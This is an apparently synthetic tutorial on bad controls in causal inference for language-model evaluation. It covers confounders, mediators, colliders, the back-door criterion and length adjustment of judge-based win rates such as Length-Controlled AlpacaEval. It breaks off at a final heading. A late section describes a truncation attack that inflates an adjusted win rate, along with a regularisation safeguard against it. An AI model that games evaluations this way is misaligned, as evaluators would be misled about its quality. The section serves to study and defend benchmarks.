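# Bad controls: when adjusting language model results for length, capability or correctness removes real signal

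## What it means to control for a variable

In causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, a *bad control* is a variable that moves an estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to measure when the analyst adjusts for it. Economists and epidemiologists have debated bad controls for decades. Language model evaluators now face the same problem because they often adjust results for response length, a model's general capability or whether its answers were correct, and a change to a model can affect any of these.

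Suppose an analyst's team has trained a new version of a model. A second language model, called a judge, compares the old and new versions' responses to the same prompts and picks the new version's more often. The new version also writes longer responses, so the analyst has to decide whether to adjust for length.

She has some reason to. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of +17.3% in its model judges and +12.9% in its human ones, so part of the new version's lead may come from the judge favoring long answers. But longer answers can also be more thorough, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out, and then the judge may be right to prefer them. The new training is her *treatment*, the thing whose effect is in question, and the judge's preference is her *outcome*, the thing she measures to assess that effect. Whether length belongs in the analysis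 depends on how it relates to the treatment and the outcome, which she can't determine from her regression output.

### Comparison at equal values

Controlling for a variable, or adjusting for it, means comparing cases that have the same value of that variable. One way to do this is to stratify, which means sorting cases into groups by that value, comparing treated with untreated cases within each group, and averaging the differences. Another is to match each treated case with an untreated case that has the same or nearly the same value. Filtering is a cruder method that keeps only the cases within a narrow band of values. Regression uses all the cases at once to estimate the difference between treated and untreated cases at equal values, and it relies on the fitted line where there are few treated and untreated cases with the same value.

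All four methods appear in work on AI models. *Play Favorites* (2025), which estimates how far judges overrate their own outputs, added a length term to its regression for each judge, and the estimates hardly changed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated how scores change with length, then lowered the scores of responses longer than a reference length and raised those of shorter ones. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a test of image generators, filtered its prompts to those of 50 to 77 tokens, keeping about 100 at each difficulty level.

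Because filtering and matching look like data preparation, an analyst who would hesitate to add a length term to a regression may filter on length without noticing that this also controls for length. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) classifies both stratification and matching as adjustment. The points below about adjustment apply to all of these methods.

### A case where adjusting is right

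Suppose a company runs two models and a router that sends most hard prompts to model A and most easy ones to model B. After 200 prompts the record looks like this.

| Prompts | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

A trails B by 14 points when all prompts are pooled, but leads by 10 points among easy prompts and by 10 points among hard prompts. The pooled figure correctly describes what happened, but it is a poor guide to which model the company should use because it compares A's work on mostly hard prompts with B's work on mostly easy ones. If each model had received equal numbers of easy and hard prompts and kept its success rate on each kind, A would have scored 70% and B 60%.

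Two facts about difficulty make the adjusted comparison the right one here. Each prompt was easy or hard before either model answered, so neither model could have changed its difficulty. And difficulty affected which model got the prompt. (If the router also used something else that bears on success, say the prompt's language, then the 10 points could still mislead.)

The same problem arises in real evaluations that have no router. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on English questions from one benchmark and Indian-language questions from another, and the Indian-language questions were harder for the models. The paper therefore compares results within levels of difficulty. For each model tested, it scores a question's difficulty by the share of the *other* models that answered it correctly. With four models, this score is coarse, because it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3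 or 1. But it excludes the tested model's own answer, which would make the score partly a result of what is being studied. The paper still does not attribute the remaining gap to language, because the two benchmarks may also differ in subjects, answer options and translation.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) explain adjustment using three small patterns of arrows.

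A *confounder* is a common cause of treatment and outcome. Difficulty was one in the router example:

model that answers ← prompt difficulty → correct answer

Difficulty affects both which model is used and whether the answer is correct, so model and correctness would be associated even if the models were equally good. Comparing models at equal difficulty removes that association and leaves the model's effect on correctness.

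A *mediator* is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome:

new training → response length → judge's preference

Comparing at equal values of the middle variable also removes the association that runs through it, but here that association is part of the training's effect. If training affected preference only through length, the adjusted difference would be zero however large the real effect was.

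In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), ten models wrote patient descriptions, some from a plain request and some under a condition built on a cognitive formulation, which is a psychologist's account of what keeps a patient's difficulties going. Adding length to the regression removed 65% of the formulation's effect on a rating item called Threat, but less than 10% of its effect on the items for Strategies and Appraisals. The paper attributes the loss on Threat to mediation, not confounding. The design supports ruling out confounding, because the researchers chose the condition before any text existed, so the text's length cannot have influenced that choice. But 65% may not be the share of the effect that occurs through length, because content about threat may raise the rating itself and make the text longer only as a by-product.

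The size of the drop in a coefficient after adjustment doesn't show whether the adjustment removed bias or part of the effect. In a linear model with standardised variables, suppose *a* is the strength of the arrow from treatment to outcome, *b* the strength of the arrow between treatment and a third variable, and *c* the strength of the arrow from the third variable to the outcome. A regression on the treatment alone gives a treatment coefficient of *a* + *bc*, and adding the third variable changes it to *a*. When the third variable is a confounder, as Cinelli and colleagues derive, *bc* is spurious and *a* is the effect. If the treatment causes the third variable instead, the two regressions give the same coefficients, but *a* + *bc* is the whole effect and the adjustment removes part of it. The same data fit both graphs equally well, so an analyst has to get the direction of the arrow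 from the order of events, an experiment or knowledge of how the system works.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Left alone it creates no association between them. Adjusting for it does, even if they were independent. Suppose a team reviews a log that keeps every conversation in which the model wrote code and every conversation in which the user complained:

code in the response → entry in the log ← user complaint

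Suppose that 200 of 1,000 conversations contain code and 100 draw complaints. If the two are unrelated, 20 conversations have both, and the complaint rate is 10% with or without code. The log holds only the 280 conversations that have code, a complaint or both. Among the 200 with code, the complaint rate is still 10%. Among the other 80 it is 100%, because a conversation without code is logged only if it draws a complaint. A reviewer who worked from the log alone would conclude that writing code prevents complaints. She ran no regression and may not think she controlled for anything, but she filtered on the collider by looking only at logged conversations.

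A *post-treatment variable* is any variable that the treatment can affect. It may be a mediator, a collider or both. Length in the analyst's problem is probably both, because it depends on the new training and on how much the prompt demands, and those demands can also affect the judge's verdict in other ways. If she looks only at 400-word answers, she may be comparing the old, terser version on demanding prompts with the new version on simple ones. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) set aside its own length-adjusted result for this kind of reason.

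### Total and direct effects

Analysts sometimes have good reason to hold a mediator fixed, because they want to know the effect at a particular value of that mediator.

The *total effect* of a treatment is the whole change in the outcome that the treatment causes, through every path. With *X* for the treatment (1 for the new training, 0 for the old) and *Y* for the outcome, it is

E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0)]

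where E stands for the average and "do" marks a value that someone sets by intervention, as opposed to a value that someone merely observes. The *controlled direct effect* is the change that the treatment causes when an intervention also holds a mediator *Z* at some value *z*:

E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1), do(*Z* = *z*)] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0), do(*Z* = *z*)]

Suppose the new training adds 100 words to the average response, each extra 100 words raises the win rate by 4 points, and better facts raise it by another 3 points at any length. The total effect is 7 points and the direct effect is 3. Someone choosing which version to release needs the total effect if response length is unrestricted, or the direct effect if their product cuts every answer to the same length. In the second case, they should also state the length, because the direct effect can differ between values of *z*. For example, better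 facts may add little to the win rate when replies are 20 words long.

Adjusting for observed length does not always give the direct effect either. Cinelli and colleagues show that it fails when an unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, as the demands of the prompt do in the analyst's case. The term do(*Z* = *z*) in the formula means making responses a certain length, such as 400 words, which is different from selecting responses that happened to be that long.

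A variable has its role only relative to a treatment and an outcome, so a new question can change it. Suppose the analyst drops the comparison of training methods and asks whether bulleted lists sway the judge. She has a pile of existing responses, with and without lists. Longer responses have more room for lists, and the judge may like length for its own sake:

bulleted list ← response length → judge's preference

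Length is now a confounder, and she has good reason to adjust for it. The column in her spreadsheet has not changed at all.

When comparing two image generators, it is safe to restrict the test to prompts of similar length, since the prompts exist before either generator runs. But *Imag-Eval* used such a filter, keeping prompts of 50 to 77 tokens, to study how a prompt's compositional difficulty affects accuracy. Asking for more objects and relations tends to make a prompt longer, so length is partly a consequence of difficulty. A control variable needs to precede the treatment, in this case difficulty, and not just the response. Within the filtered range, accuracy still fell with difficulty in most skills. This is good evidence that difficulty matters at a given length, but weaker evidence about how much it matters overall.

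### Where the term comes from

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum analysed the problem in 1984, in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*. He wrote that in observational studies, estimates that adjust only for pre-treatment variables and estimates that also adjust for post-treatment ones can each be biased, for different reasons. He thought adjusting for a post-treatment variable might be advisable when it stands in for something important that nobody measured before the treatment, as test scores from the second year of high school might stand in for earlier scores. He thought it might also be advisable when the groups differ a good deal on a variable that the treatment was not expected to affect much. In both cases he wanted the analyst to try a range of assumptions about how much the treatment had changed the variable.

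The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke popularized the phrase "bad control". Their 2009 textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* describes bad controls as variables that could just as well be outcomes of the experiment, and good controls as variables already settled when the treatment was determined. Their example is the effect of a college degree on earnings. College affects occupation, so comparing the earnings of graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation is hard to interpret, even if a lottery decided who went to college.

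Controlling only for variables fixed before the treatment is a useful rule, but an incomplete one. In *Comments on Bad Control*, on the Mostly Harmless Econometrics website, Angrist and Pischke accepted the economist Derek Neal's objection that their discussion left readers thinking any control fixed in advance must help. Comparisons within families or between twins, for example, can make the bias worse. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, a blog post that grew into their article, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) replaced the timing rule with the back-door criterion, which uses the arrows in a causal diagram. On their account, some pre-treatment variables are bad controls and some post-treatment variables do no harm.

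Economists also use "bad control" in a narrower sense. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, study designs that compare the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. They reserve the term for a variable that the treatment affects *and* that helps to predict how the outcome would have changed without treatment. The usual advice to drop such a variable assumes that it doesn't help with this prediction. They propose estimating the value the variable would have taken without treatment and adjusting for that, or in some cases adjusting for its value before treatment. When they applied their methods to workers who lost their jobs, with occupation as the bad control, the estimated earnings losses were roughly 30% smaller than when occupation was either included directly or left out.

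## Deciding from a causal graph whether to adjust

An analyst can decide whether to adjust for a variable before running any regression. She draws a causal graph of how the data arose and looks for controls that remove misleading associations but leave the treatment's effect intact.

Suppose a company's assistant can search the company's documents before it answers. Users switch the search on or off for each question, and a grader scores every answer for quality. The company wants to use its logs to estimate how much the search improves the score.

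### The steps in order

1. Name the treatment and the outcome. Here the treatment is having the search on, and the outcome is the quality score.
2. Say whether the question concerns the total effect or a direct effect. The company is deciding whether to leave the search on for everyone, so it wants the total effect.
3. Sort the other variables by when they took their values. The question's difficulty, its wording and the user's expertise all came before the user touched the switch. Whether the search found a useful passage, how long the answer was and whether the user complained all came after.
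4. Draw the arrows, including those from causes that nobody measured. The logs don't record expertise, but expert users may search more often and also write more specific questions.
5. Find the back-door paths, which are the paths between treatment and outcome that start with an arrow into the treatment.
6. Choose a set of controls that blocks all of them.
7. Check that no control in the set is a descendant of the treatment, meaning a variable that someone could reach from the treatment by following arrows forward.

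For the search tool, the main paths might look like this:

search on ← question difficulty → quality score

search on ← user's expertise → question wording → quality score

search on → useful passage found → quality score

The paths through difficulty and expertise are back-door paths. Adjusting for difficulty blocks the first. The company can't adjust for expertise, but it can block the second by adjusting for wording, which lies between expertise and the score. The switch affects neither difficulty nor wording, so the company should adjust for both and leave out the passage, the answer's length and the complaint.

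The sorting in step 3 depends on when a variable took its value, not when someone recorded it. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, gives the example of a birth date, which is still a pre-treatment variable even if a researcher collects it after the treatment. Likewise, someone could rate the difficulty of the company's questions a year later, as long as she didn't see the answers. But a trait that can change may have a different value by the time someone measures it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* describes an experiment on how the framing of a source affects its credibility, in which the investigators measure religiosity only at the end. By then both the framing and the credibility may have changed it.

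In step 4, leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means that one variable does not directly affect another, while an arrow means only that it may. An analyst who is unsure should therefore draw the arrow and check whether her choice of controls is still valid.

### The back-door criterion

The last three steps apply a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A set of controls satisfies the *back-door criterion* if

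- no control in the set is a descendant of the treatment, and
- the set blocks every path between treatment and outcome that contains an arrow into the treatment.

A path here is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of controls blocks a path if it includes at least one mediator or common cause on that path. It also blocks a path that contains at least one collider for which the set includes neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

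The path requirement covers associations that existed before the treatment had any effect. It applies to the whole set of adjustment variables, so a variable can be useless or harmful to adjust for alone but useful alongside another. In the search example, adjusting for difficulty alone would still leave the path through expertise open.

The ban on adjusting for descendants of the treatment prevents two errors. Some paths that start with an arrow *out of* the treatment run forward all the way to the outcome. These paths are part of the effect, so adjusting for a variable on one would remove some of that effect. On any other path that starts this way, the arrows reverse direction somewhere, and the variable where they first reverse is a collider that the treatment affects. Such a path stays blocked unless the analyst adjusts for that collider or one of its descendants, all of which are also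 descendants of the treatment.

When a set of controls *Z* satisfies the criterion, the average outcome under an intervention is

E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)] = E[ E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Z*] ]

The inner average is the mean outcome among cases with treatment *x* at each value of the controls. The outer average weights those means by how common each value is among all cases, whatever their treatment. In the router example, this calculation produced the 70% and 60% success rates.

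If the company assigned the search at random, no arrows would run into the treatment, so there would be no back-door paths. The empty set would satisfy the criterion, and the company could compare the two groups without any controls.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, as *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) notes, so some sets that fail it are still safe to adjust for. In Okubo's simplest case, the treatment affects both the outcome and a third variable connected to nothing else. Adjusting for that variable reduces precision somewhat but causes no bias. The more permissive *adjustment criterion* allows it. This rule forbids only descendants of variables on the causal path from treatment to outcome, including the outcome itself, and still requires the set to block every non-causal path.

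The exception has limited use for language model data. Suppose the search slows the assistant down and the delay does not affect the score. Response time would still be a safe control only if nothing unmeasured affected both the delay and the quality of the answer. That is hard to believe, because an obscure question can make an answer both slow and poor.

### What different controls do

Cinelli and colleagues work through eighteen small graphs and some variations. The table shows the main patterns, with *Z* as the possible control and *U* as an unmeasured cause. In each graph, *X* may also affect *Y* directly.

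| Graph | What adjusting for *Z* does to an estimate of the total effect |
|---|---|
| X ← Z → Y | Removes confounding |
| X ← U → Z → Y | Removes confounding by U |
| X ← Z → mediator → Y | Removes confounding |
| Z → Y | Causes no bias and usually adds precision |
| Z → X | Causes no bias by itself but costs precision |
| X → Z → Y | Removes the part of the effect that runs through Z |
| X → mediator → Y, mediator → Z | Removes some of the effect that runs through the mediator |
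| X → Z ← U → Y | Creates a spurious association |
| X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y | Creates a spurious association |
| X → Y → Z | Distorts the effect |

A good control doesn't have to directly cause both the treatment and the outcome. In the example, question wording doesn't directly cause search use, but adjusting for it blocks the path from expertise. A variable that causes both the treatment and a mediator can also confound the estimate. For example, staff in departments with tidier documents may search more often, and their searches may find more useful passages. Adjusting for department then removes this confounding, even if department doesn't affect the score in any other way.

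Some controls affect only the precision of the estimate. If the company randomised the search, difficulty would no longer be a confounder, but it would still explain much of the variation in scores, so adjusting for it would narrow the margin of error. Adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment widens the margin of error. For example, if the search is on by default in some offices and the default affects the score only through search use, adjusting for the default leaves less variation in search use from which to estimate the effect.

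If unmeasured confounding remains, adjusting for the default also increases the bias. Search use varies partly because of the default and partly because of the hidden confounder. Adjusting for the default removes the variation it causes, which is harmless, so the confounder accounts for more of what is left. In the linear, standardised model of Cinelli and colleagues, the adjustment divides the bias by 1 minus the square of the coefficient on the arrow from the default to search use. A coefficient of 0.8 would nearly triple the bias.

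Descendants of mediators are easy to miss. Adjusting for a descendant of a variable generally adjusts in part for the variable itself. Answers that quote a useful passage tend to be longer, so length partly indicates whether the search found one. An analyst who avoids adjusting for the passage may still adjust for length and lose much of the same effect. If the standardised effect of the treatment on the mediator is 0.5 and that of the mediator on the control is 0.8, then by the formula for this graph, adjusting for the control leaves only 43% of an effect that runs wholly through the mediator. Indirect measures of a variable cause the same problem. A regression that leaves out response length but includes the cost of generating each response still adjusts for most of the length.

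Consequences of the outcome are also bad controls. Users complain more about poor answers, so the answers that drew complaints are mostly ones the grader would have scored low with or without the search. If the treatment has a standardised effect of 0.3 on the outcome, and the outcome has an effect of 0.7 on the control, adjusting shrinks the estimate from 0.3 to 0.16. Cinelli and colleagues point out that if the treatment affects the control only through the outcome, adjusting is still valid for testing *whether* there is an effect, though not for measuring it, because the adjusted estimate is zero when the true effect is zero.

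### A hidden common cause can reverse the sign

Suppose that the company does randomise the search and then adjusts for answer length anyway. How familiar the model is with a topic may affect both the length and the quality of its answer:

search on → answer length ← familiarity with the topic → quality score

Length is a collider on this path. To find out how much damage it can do, let *X* be the randomised treatment, *M* the control that comes after it, *U* the unmeasured common cause and *Y* the outcome, with

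*M* = *aX* + *dU* + *e*

*Y* = *cX* + *bM* + *gU* + noise

*U* has variance 1, *e* has variance *s*², and *X*, *U*, *e* and the noise are independent of one another. The treatment changes the outcome by *c* directly and by *ab* through *M*, so its total effect is *c* + *ab*. Because the company randomised *X*, comparing the two groups without adjustment recovers this total.

Now add *M* to the regression. Someone who knows *X* and *M* can work out *M* − *aX*, which equals *dU* + *e*. She can't separate *U* from *e*, but she can make a best linear guess at *U*:

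guess at *U* = (*M* − *aX*) · *d* / (*d*² + *s*²)

The regression can't include *U*, so *X* and *M* pick up its influence through this guess. Putting the guess in place of *U* in the equation for *Y* gives the coefficient on the treatment:

*c* − *a*·*g*·*d* / (*d*² + *s*²)

In the example, *a* is how much the search lengthens answers, *d* is how much familiarity lengthens them, and *g* is how much familiarity raises the score. The fraction *d* / (*d*² + *s*²) is how much the guess about familiarity rises with each extra unit of length. The spurious term is zero if *a*, *d* or *g* is zero, and small if *s*² is very large, because length is then mostly noise and contains little information about familiarity.

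Suppose *a* = *d* = *g* = *s* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.2. Then length has no effect on the score, and the search raises the score by 0.2. The adjusted coefficient is 0.2 − 1/2 = −0.3, so the analyst concludes that the search makes answers worse.

She gets this result because the search adds one unit of length, so when two answers are equally long, the one written without the search probably concerns a more familiar topic. On average its *U* is half a unit higher, which adds half a point to its score, more than the search adds. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

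An analyst can't detect this problem from the regression output. The coefficient on length is *b* + *gd* / (*d*² + *s*²), which is 0.5 in this case, even though length has no effect. An analyst who keeps controls because they have large coefficients would therefore keep length.

The adjusted coefficient doesn't measure the direct effect, *c*, either. If *b* isn't zero, it misses the total effect because adjusting for length removes *ab* and adds the spurious term. The analyst only has to leave length out to estimate the total effect, but to estimate the direct effect she would have to measure familiarity and adjust for both familiarity and length.

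*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrates a reversal with real data. Participants, most of them Democrats, read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants were then asked how likely they would be to vote to keep her on the Colorado court. Among the 1,182 who answered, the extra sentence lowered support by 0.214 on a four-point scale.

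The researchers then adjusted for the distance between each participant's ideology and the ideology the participant attributed to Eid. The estimate fell to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. Among participants who placed themselves within one point of Eid, the estimate was +0.257 and again statistically significant.

Participants reported their own ideology before they read anything, so randomisation should have balanced it between the groups. But the news about Trump made Eid seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. Among participants who felt close to her, those who had read about Trump averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and the others 3.7. The +0.257 comes from comparing a more conservative group with a more liberal one.

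This mistake is common even among professional experimenters. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had adjusted for, or selected cases on, something the treatment could have affected. The same reversal occurred in language model research when *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* added length to a regression and the sign of a training effect flipped.

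### M-bias

A variable can also be a collider when it comes *before* the treatment. Suppose that the company held a workshop on an unrelated subject before it introduced the search. Employees who like new tools tended to go, and they also use the search more. Employees on badly organised projects went too, hoping for help, and their questions get poorer answers:

search on ← liking for new tools → attended workshop ← disorganised project → quality score

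This graph is shaped like an M when drawn with the causes at the top, so statisticians call the error from adjusting for attendance *M-bias*. Attendance affects neither search use nor quality, but it looks like a confounder because it came first and predicts both. It is a collider, so the path through it is blocked until we adjust for it. Among people who attended, those with no liking for new tools probably came because their project was disorganised. The search users in that group therefore have better-organised projects on average, and the adjusted estimate wrongly attributes the effect of that difference to search.

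Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin, among others, have advised adjusting for pre-treatment variables without looking for such structures. Pearl objected that following this advice can introduce bias where there was none.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the size of M-bias in linear models. M-bias arises along a path of four arrows, and with standardised variables it is roughly the product of their strengths, so it is usually small. If every arrow has strength 0.3, M-bias is about 0.008. Failing to adjust for an ordinary confounder with arrows of the same strength causes a bias of 0.09, about eleven times as large. Adjusting for the post-treatment collider from the previous example causes a bias of about 0.03, because its path contains three arrows.

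Ding and Miratrix also show that if the two hidden causes in an M-bias graph are even slightly correlated, adjusting often does more good than harm, because the correlation creates confounding that adjusting can reduce. With a correlation of 0.2 and arrow strengths of 0.2, the adjusted estimate has about 71% of the bias of the unadjusted one. They conclude that adjusting for a pre-treatment variable is generally the better choice.

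That is a sensible default when the arrows are weak, as they usually are in studies of people. It's less safe for software logs, where a filter or routing rule can determine a variable almost completely. If each arrow has a strength of 0.7, M-bias is about 0.32. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) leaves open whether the bias is ever large enough to justify giving up such a simple rule.

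Sometimes the estimate is biased whether or not you adjust. If the workshop also taught people to ask better questions, attendance would be a confounder as well as a collider, so adjusting for it would block one back-door path and open another. Cinelli and colleagues show that the graph alone can't determine which option has the smaller bias, though it may help to run a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong the hidden causes would have to be to change the conclusion.

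### Why the data can't choose the graph

All of these decisions depend on having the right graph, and a graph with length as a confounder can fit the data exactly as well as one with length as a mediator. Suppose the arrow between the search and answer length has a standardised coefficient of 0.5, the one from length to the quality score 0.4, and the one from the search to the score 0.2. Whichever way the first arrow points, the search and the score have a correlation of 0.4, and adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient on the search from 0.4 to 0.2. The total effect of the search is 0.2 if length is a confounder and 0.4 if it is a mediator, and a larger sample wouldn't help to tell which is right.

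Data can rule out some graphs. For instance, if the search and the score were independent causes of length with no other connection, they would be uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.4. However, an algorithm that selects controls by how well they predict the treatment and the outcome can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator, because a mediator often predicts both well. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) cautions against automated selection because some of the variables it selects can add bias.

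In the search example, length cannot be a confounder, because no answer has a length until after the user has set the switch. Timing is less helpful when a variable changes repeatedly. Sociologists have long argued over whether to adjust for occupation when they estimate how much union membership raises wages. Occupation may affect who joins a union, and membership may affect a worker's later occupation. Okubo considers a graph in which both are true and finds that no set of controls works if the data record occupation only once. A chat log that records only the average answer length can have the same problem. Long answers early in a conversation may lead a user to switch on the search, which then changes the length of later answers, so the average mixes a cause of the treatment with an effect of it. The log has to record the length of each answer separately.

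How the data came about is also evidence about which arrows belong in the graph. If the company assigned the search by coin flip, no other variable in the graph can have an arrow into it. If the company used a rule, only the variables in that rule, and their causes, can explain who got the search.

Analysts of language models can often intervene more easily than sociologists can. The company can run the same questions with the search on and then off. If the answers change length, there is a causal path from the search to length, and the company should leave length out when it estimates the total effect. To estimate a direct effect, the company would also need to know whether length affects the score and whether something unmeasured affects both, which this experiment doesn't show.

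## Adjusting judged comparisons for response length

In a judged comparison, thoroughness is an obvious candidate for an unmeasured variable that affects both length and score. The analyst from the opening example suspects that the judge rewards length as such, but the new training may also have made the responses more thorough. If both are true, there are two routes from the training to the score:

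new training → thoroughness → judge's score

new training → thoroughness → response length → judge's score

The last arrow of the second route is the judge's bias. The analyst wants to remove only that arrow, but adjusting for length can remove much more.

### How length takes credit for thoroughness

Let *X* be 1 for the new training and 0 for the old, and suppose that

- thoroughness is *T* = *aX* + *u*, where *u* has variance 3,
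- length is *L* = *T* + *e*, where *e* has variance 1,
- true quality is *T*, and
- the judge's score is *S* = *T* + 0.2*L*.

The terms *u* and *e* are random variation, independent of each other and of the training. Let *a* = 1. The training then raises true quality by 1. It also adds one unit of length, which raises the judge's score by an undeserved 0.2, so the raw gain is 1.2.

To get the length-adjusted gain, the analyst regresses *S* on *X* and *L*. She can't include *T*, because nobody measured it, but *X* and *L* together contain a good deal of information about it. Subtracting the training's average effect from length leaves *L* − *aX* = *u* + *e*. This has variance 4, of which *u* contributes 3, so the best linear guess at *u* is three quarters of it. The best guess at thoroughness is then

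*aX* + ¾(*L* − *aX*) = *a*(1 − ¾)*X* + ¾*L*

and putting this guess in place of *T* in the judge's score gives

*a*(1 − ¾)*X* + (¾ + 0.2)*L* = 0.25*X* + 0.95*L*

The length-adjusted gain is 0.25, a quarter of the true gain. (The formula for a hidden common cause, with *u* as the cause, gives the same number.) The coefficient on length is 0.95, although the judge gives only 0.2 for length itself. The other 0.75 is credit for thoroughness, which is included in the length coefficient because length is a proxy for thoroughness.

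As in the search example, the adjustment compares unlike cases. When the two versions' responses are equally long, *u* averages three quarters of a unit higher for the old version, which cancels most of the new version's lead.

The adjustment does remove the judge's bias, whatever its size. If the judge gave 2 points per unit of length instead of 0.2, the adjusted gain would still be 0.25, while the raw gain would rise to 3. The true gain is 1, so the adjusted gain would then be more accurate. With the 0.2-point bias, the raw gain is more accurate, since it is off by 0.2 and the adjusted gain is off by 0.75.

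How much the adjustment removes depends on where the extra length comes from:

| Source of the extra length | Length | True gain | Raw gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | *L* = *T* + *e* | 1 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Padding | *L* = *X* + *e* | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Both | *L* = *T* + *X* + *e* | 1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Adjusting for length recovers the true gain exactly if the new training only pads the responses. But if the training also makes them more thorough, the adjusted gain is negative, and the analyst would reject a real improvement.

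She can't tell from the scores and lengths which case she is in. Suppose instead that length has nothing to do with thoroughness, the new training raises quality by only 0.25 and adds one unit of padding, and the judge adds 0.95 to the score per unit of length. The raw gain is again 1.2, and the regression again gives coefficients of 0.25 and 0.95. With suitable random variation, the two cases produce identical data, but the true gain is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

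In the first world, the controlled direct effect is the full 1 point, not 0.25, because the new version would lead by that much if someone could make all the responses equally long without changing how thorough they are. Estimating this effect requires intervening on length, for example by assigning it in an experiment.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known adjustment of this kind was made in 2024 to AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered each instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gave the probability that it preferred the tested model's answer. The win rate was the average of these probabilities. Developers soon found that they could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

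Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. They answered with a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the sum is

(*θ*ₘ − *θ*_b) + *φ*ₘ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*_b) · *γ*ₓ

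The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The second is the contribution of length, which a tanh function flattens so that the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. The third accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues note that the choice of model doesn't affect this difficulty, so including the term only adds precision.

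After the regression is fitted, the adjustment sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose a wordy model has a first term of −0.5, a length term of 0.6 and a third term of zero on every instruction. Its predicted win rate is 52% with the length term and 38% without it.

They sometimes call length a confounder, but their causal account treats it as one of several "undesirable mediators". They assume that the model's direct effect on the judge's preference reflects quality, and that its indirect effect through length is spurious. That would be right if the extra length were only padding. But they estimate *φ* separately for each model, from how its results vary between instructions. If a model's answers are longest, relative to the baseline's, where it has the most useful content to add, *φ* will include credit for thoroughness, just as the 0.95 did. Setting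 the length term to zero then removes that credit.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. Dubois and colleagues prompted models either to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the verbose prompt, while its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Averaged over models, the normalized spread across prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but the improvement varied by model. An older GPT-4 model's range moved from 9.4–23.2% to 21.6–33.8%, which is narrower relative to its score but hardly narrower in percentage points.

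It is good that the adjusted score changes less under these prompts if the verbose answers only added words. But a request for as much detail as possible may well produce useful detail, and a score that removes the effect of length will tend to remove the effect of that detail too. In the thoroughness example, the adjusted score would also change less under such prompts, and it would still be wrong about the training.

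### The truncation attack

Length control also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model would then lose when its answers were short and win when they were about as long as the baseline's, so the regression would predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted win rate was 25.9%.

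As a safeguard, they add a mild penalty on large values of *φ* (regularisation), so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model and only then to length. The penalty lowered the cheating model's score to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw win rate, and barely changed the scores of honest models.

The attack works because the attacker sets response length according to quality, which associates the two for a reason other than the judge's preference for length. A model that hasn't been set up to game the comparison unintentionally produces the same kind of association if it writes more when it has more relevant information. The safeguard limits what an attacker can gain, but it doesn't separate thorough answers from padded ones.

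Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The first averaged two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for those where it was shorter. This was much easier to game than the regression, because truncating answers raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The second divided the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised this score by only 3.6 points, but the correction did slightly worse than the regression on their other tests.

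### What agreement with human votes can show

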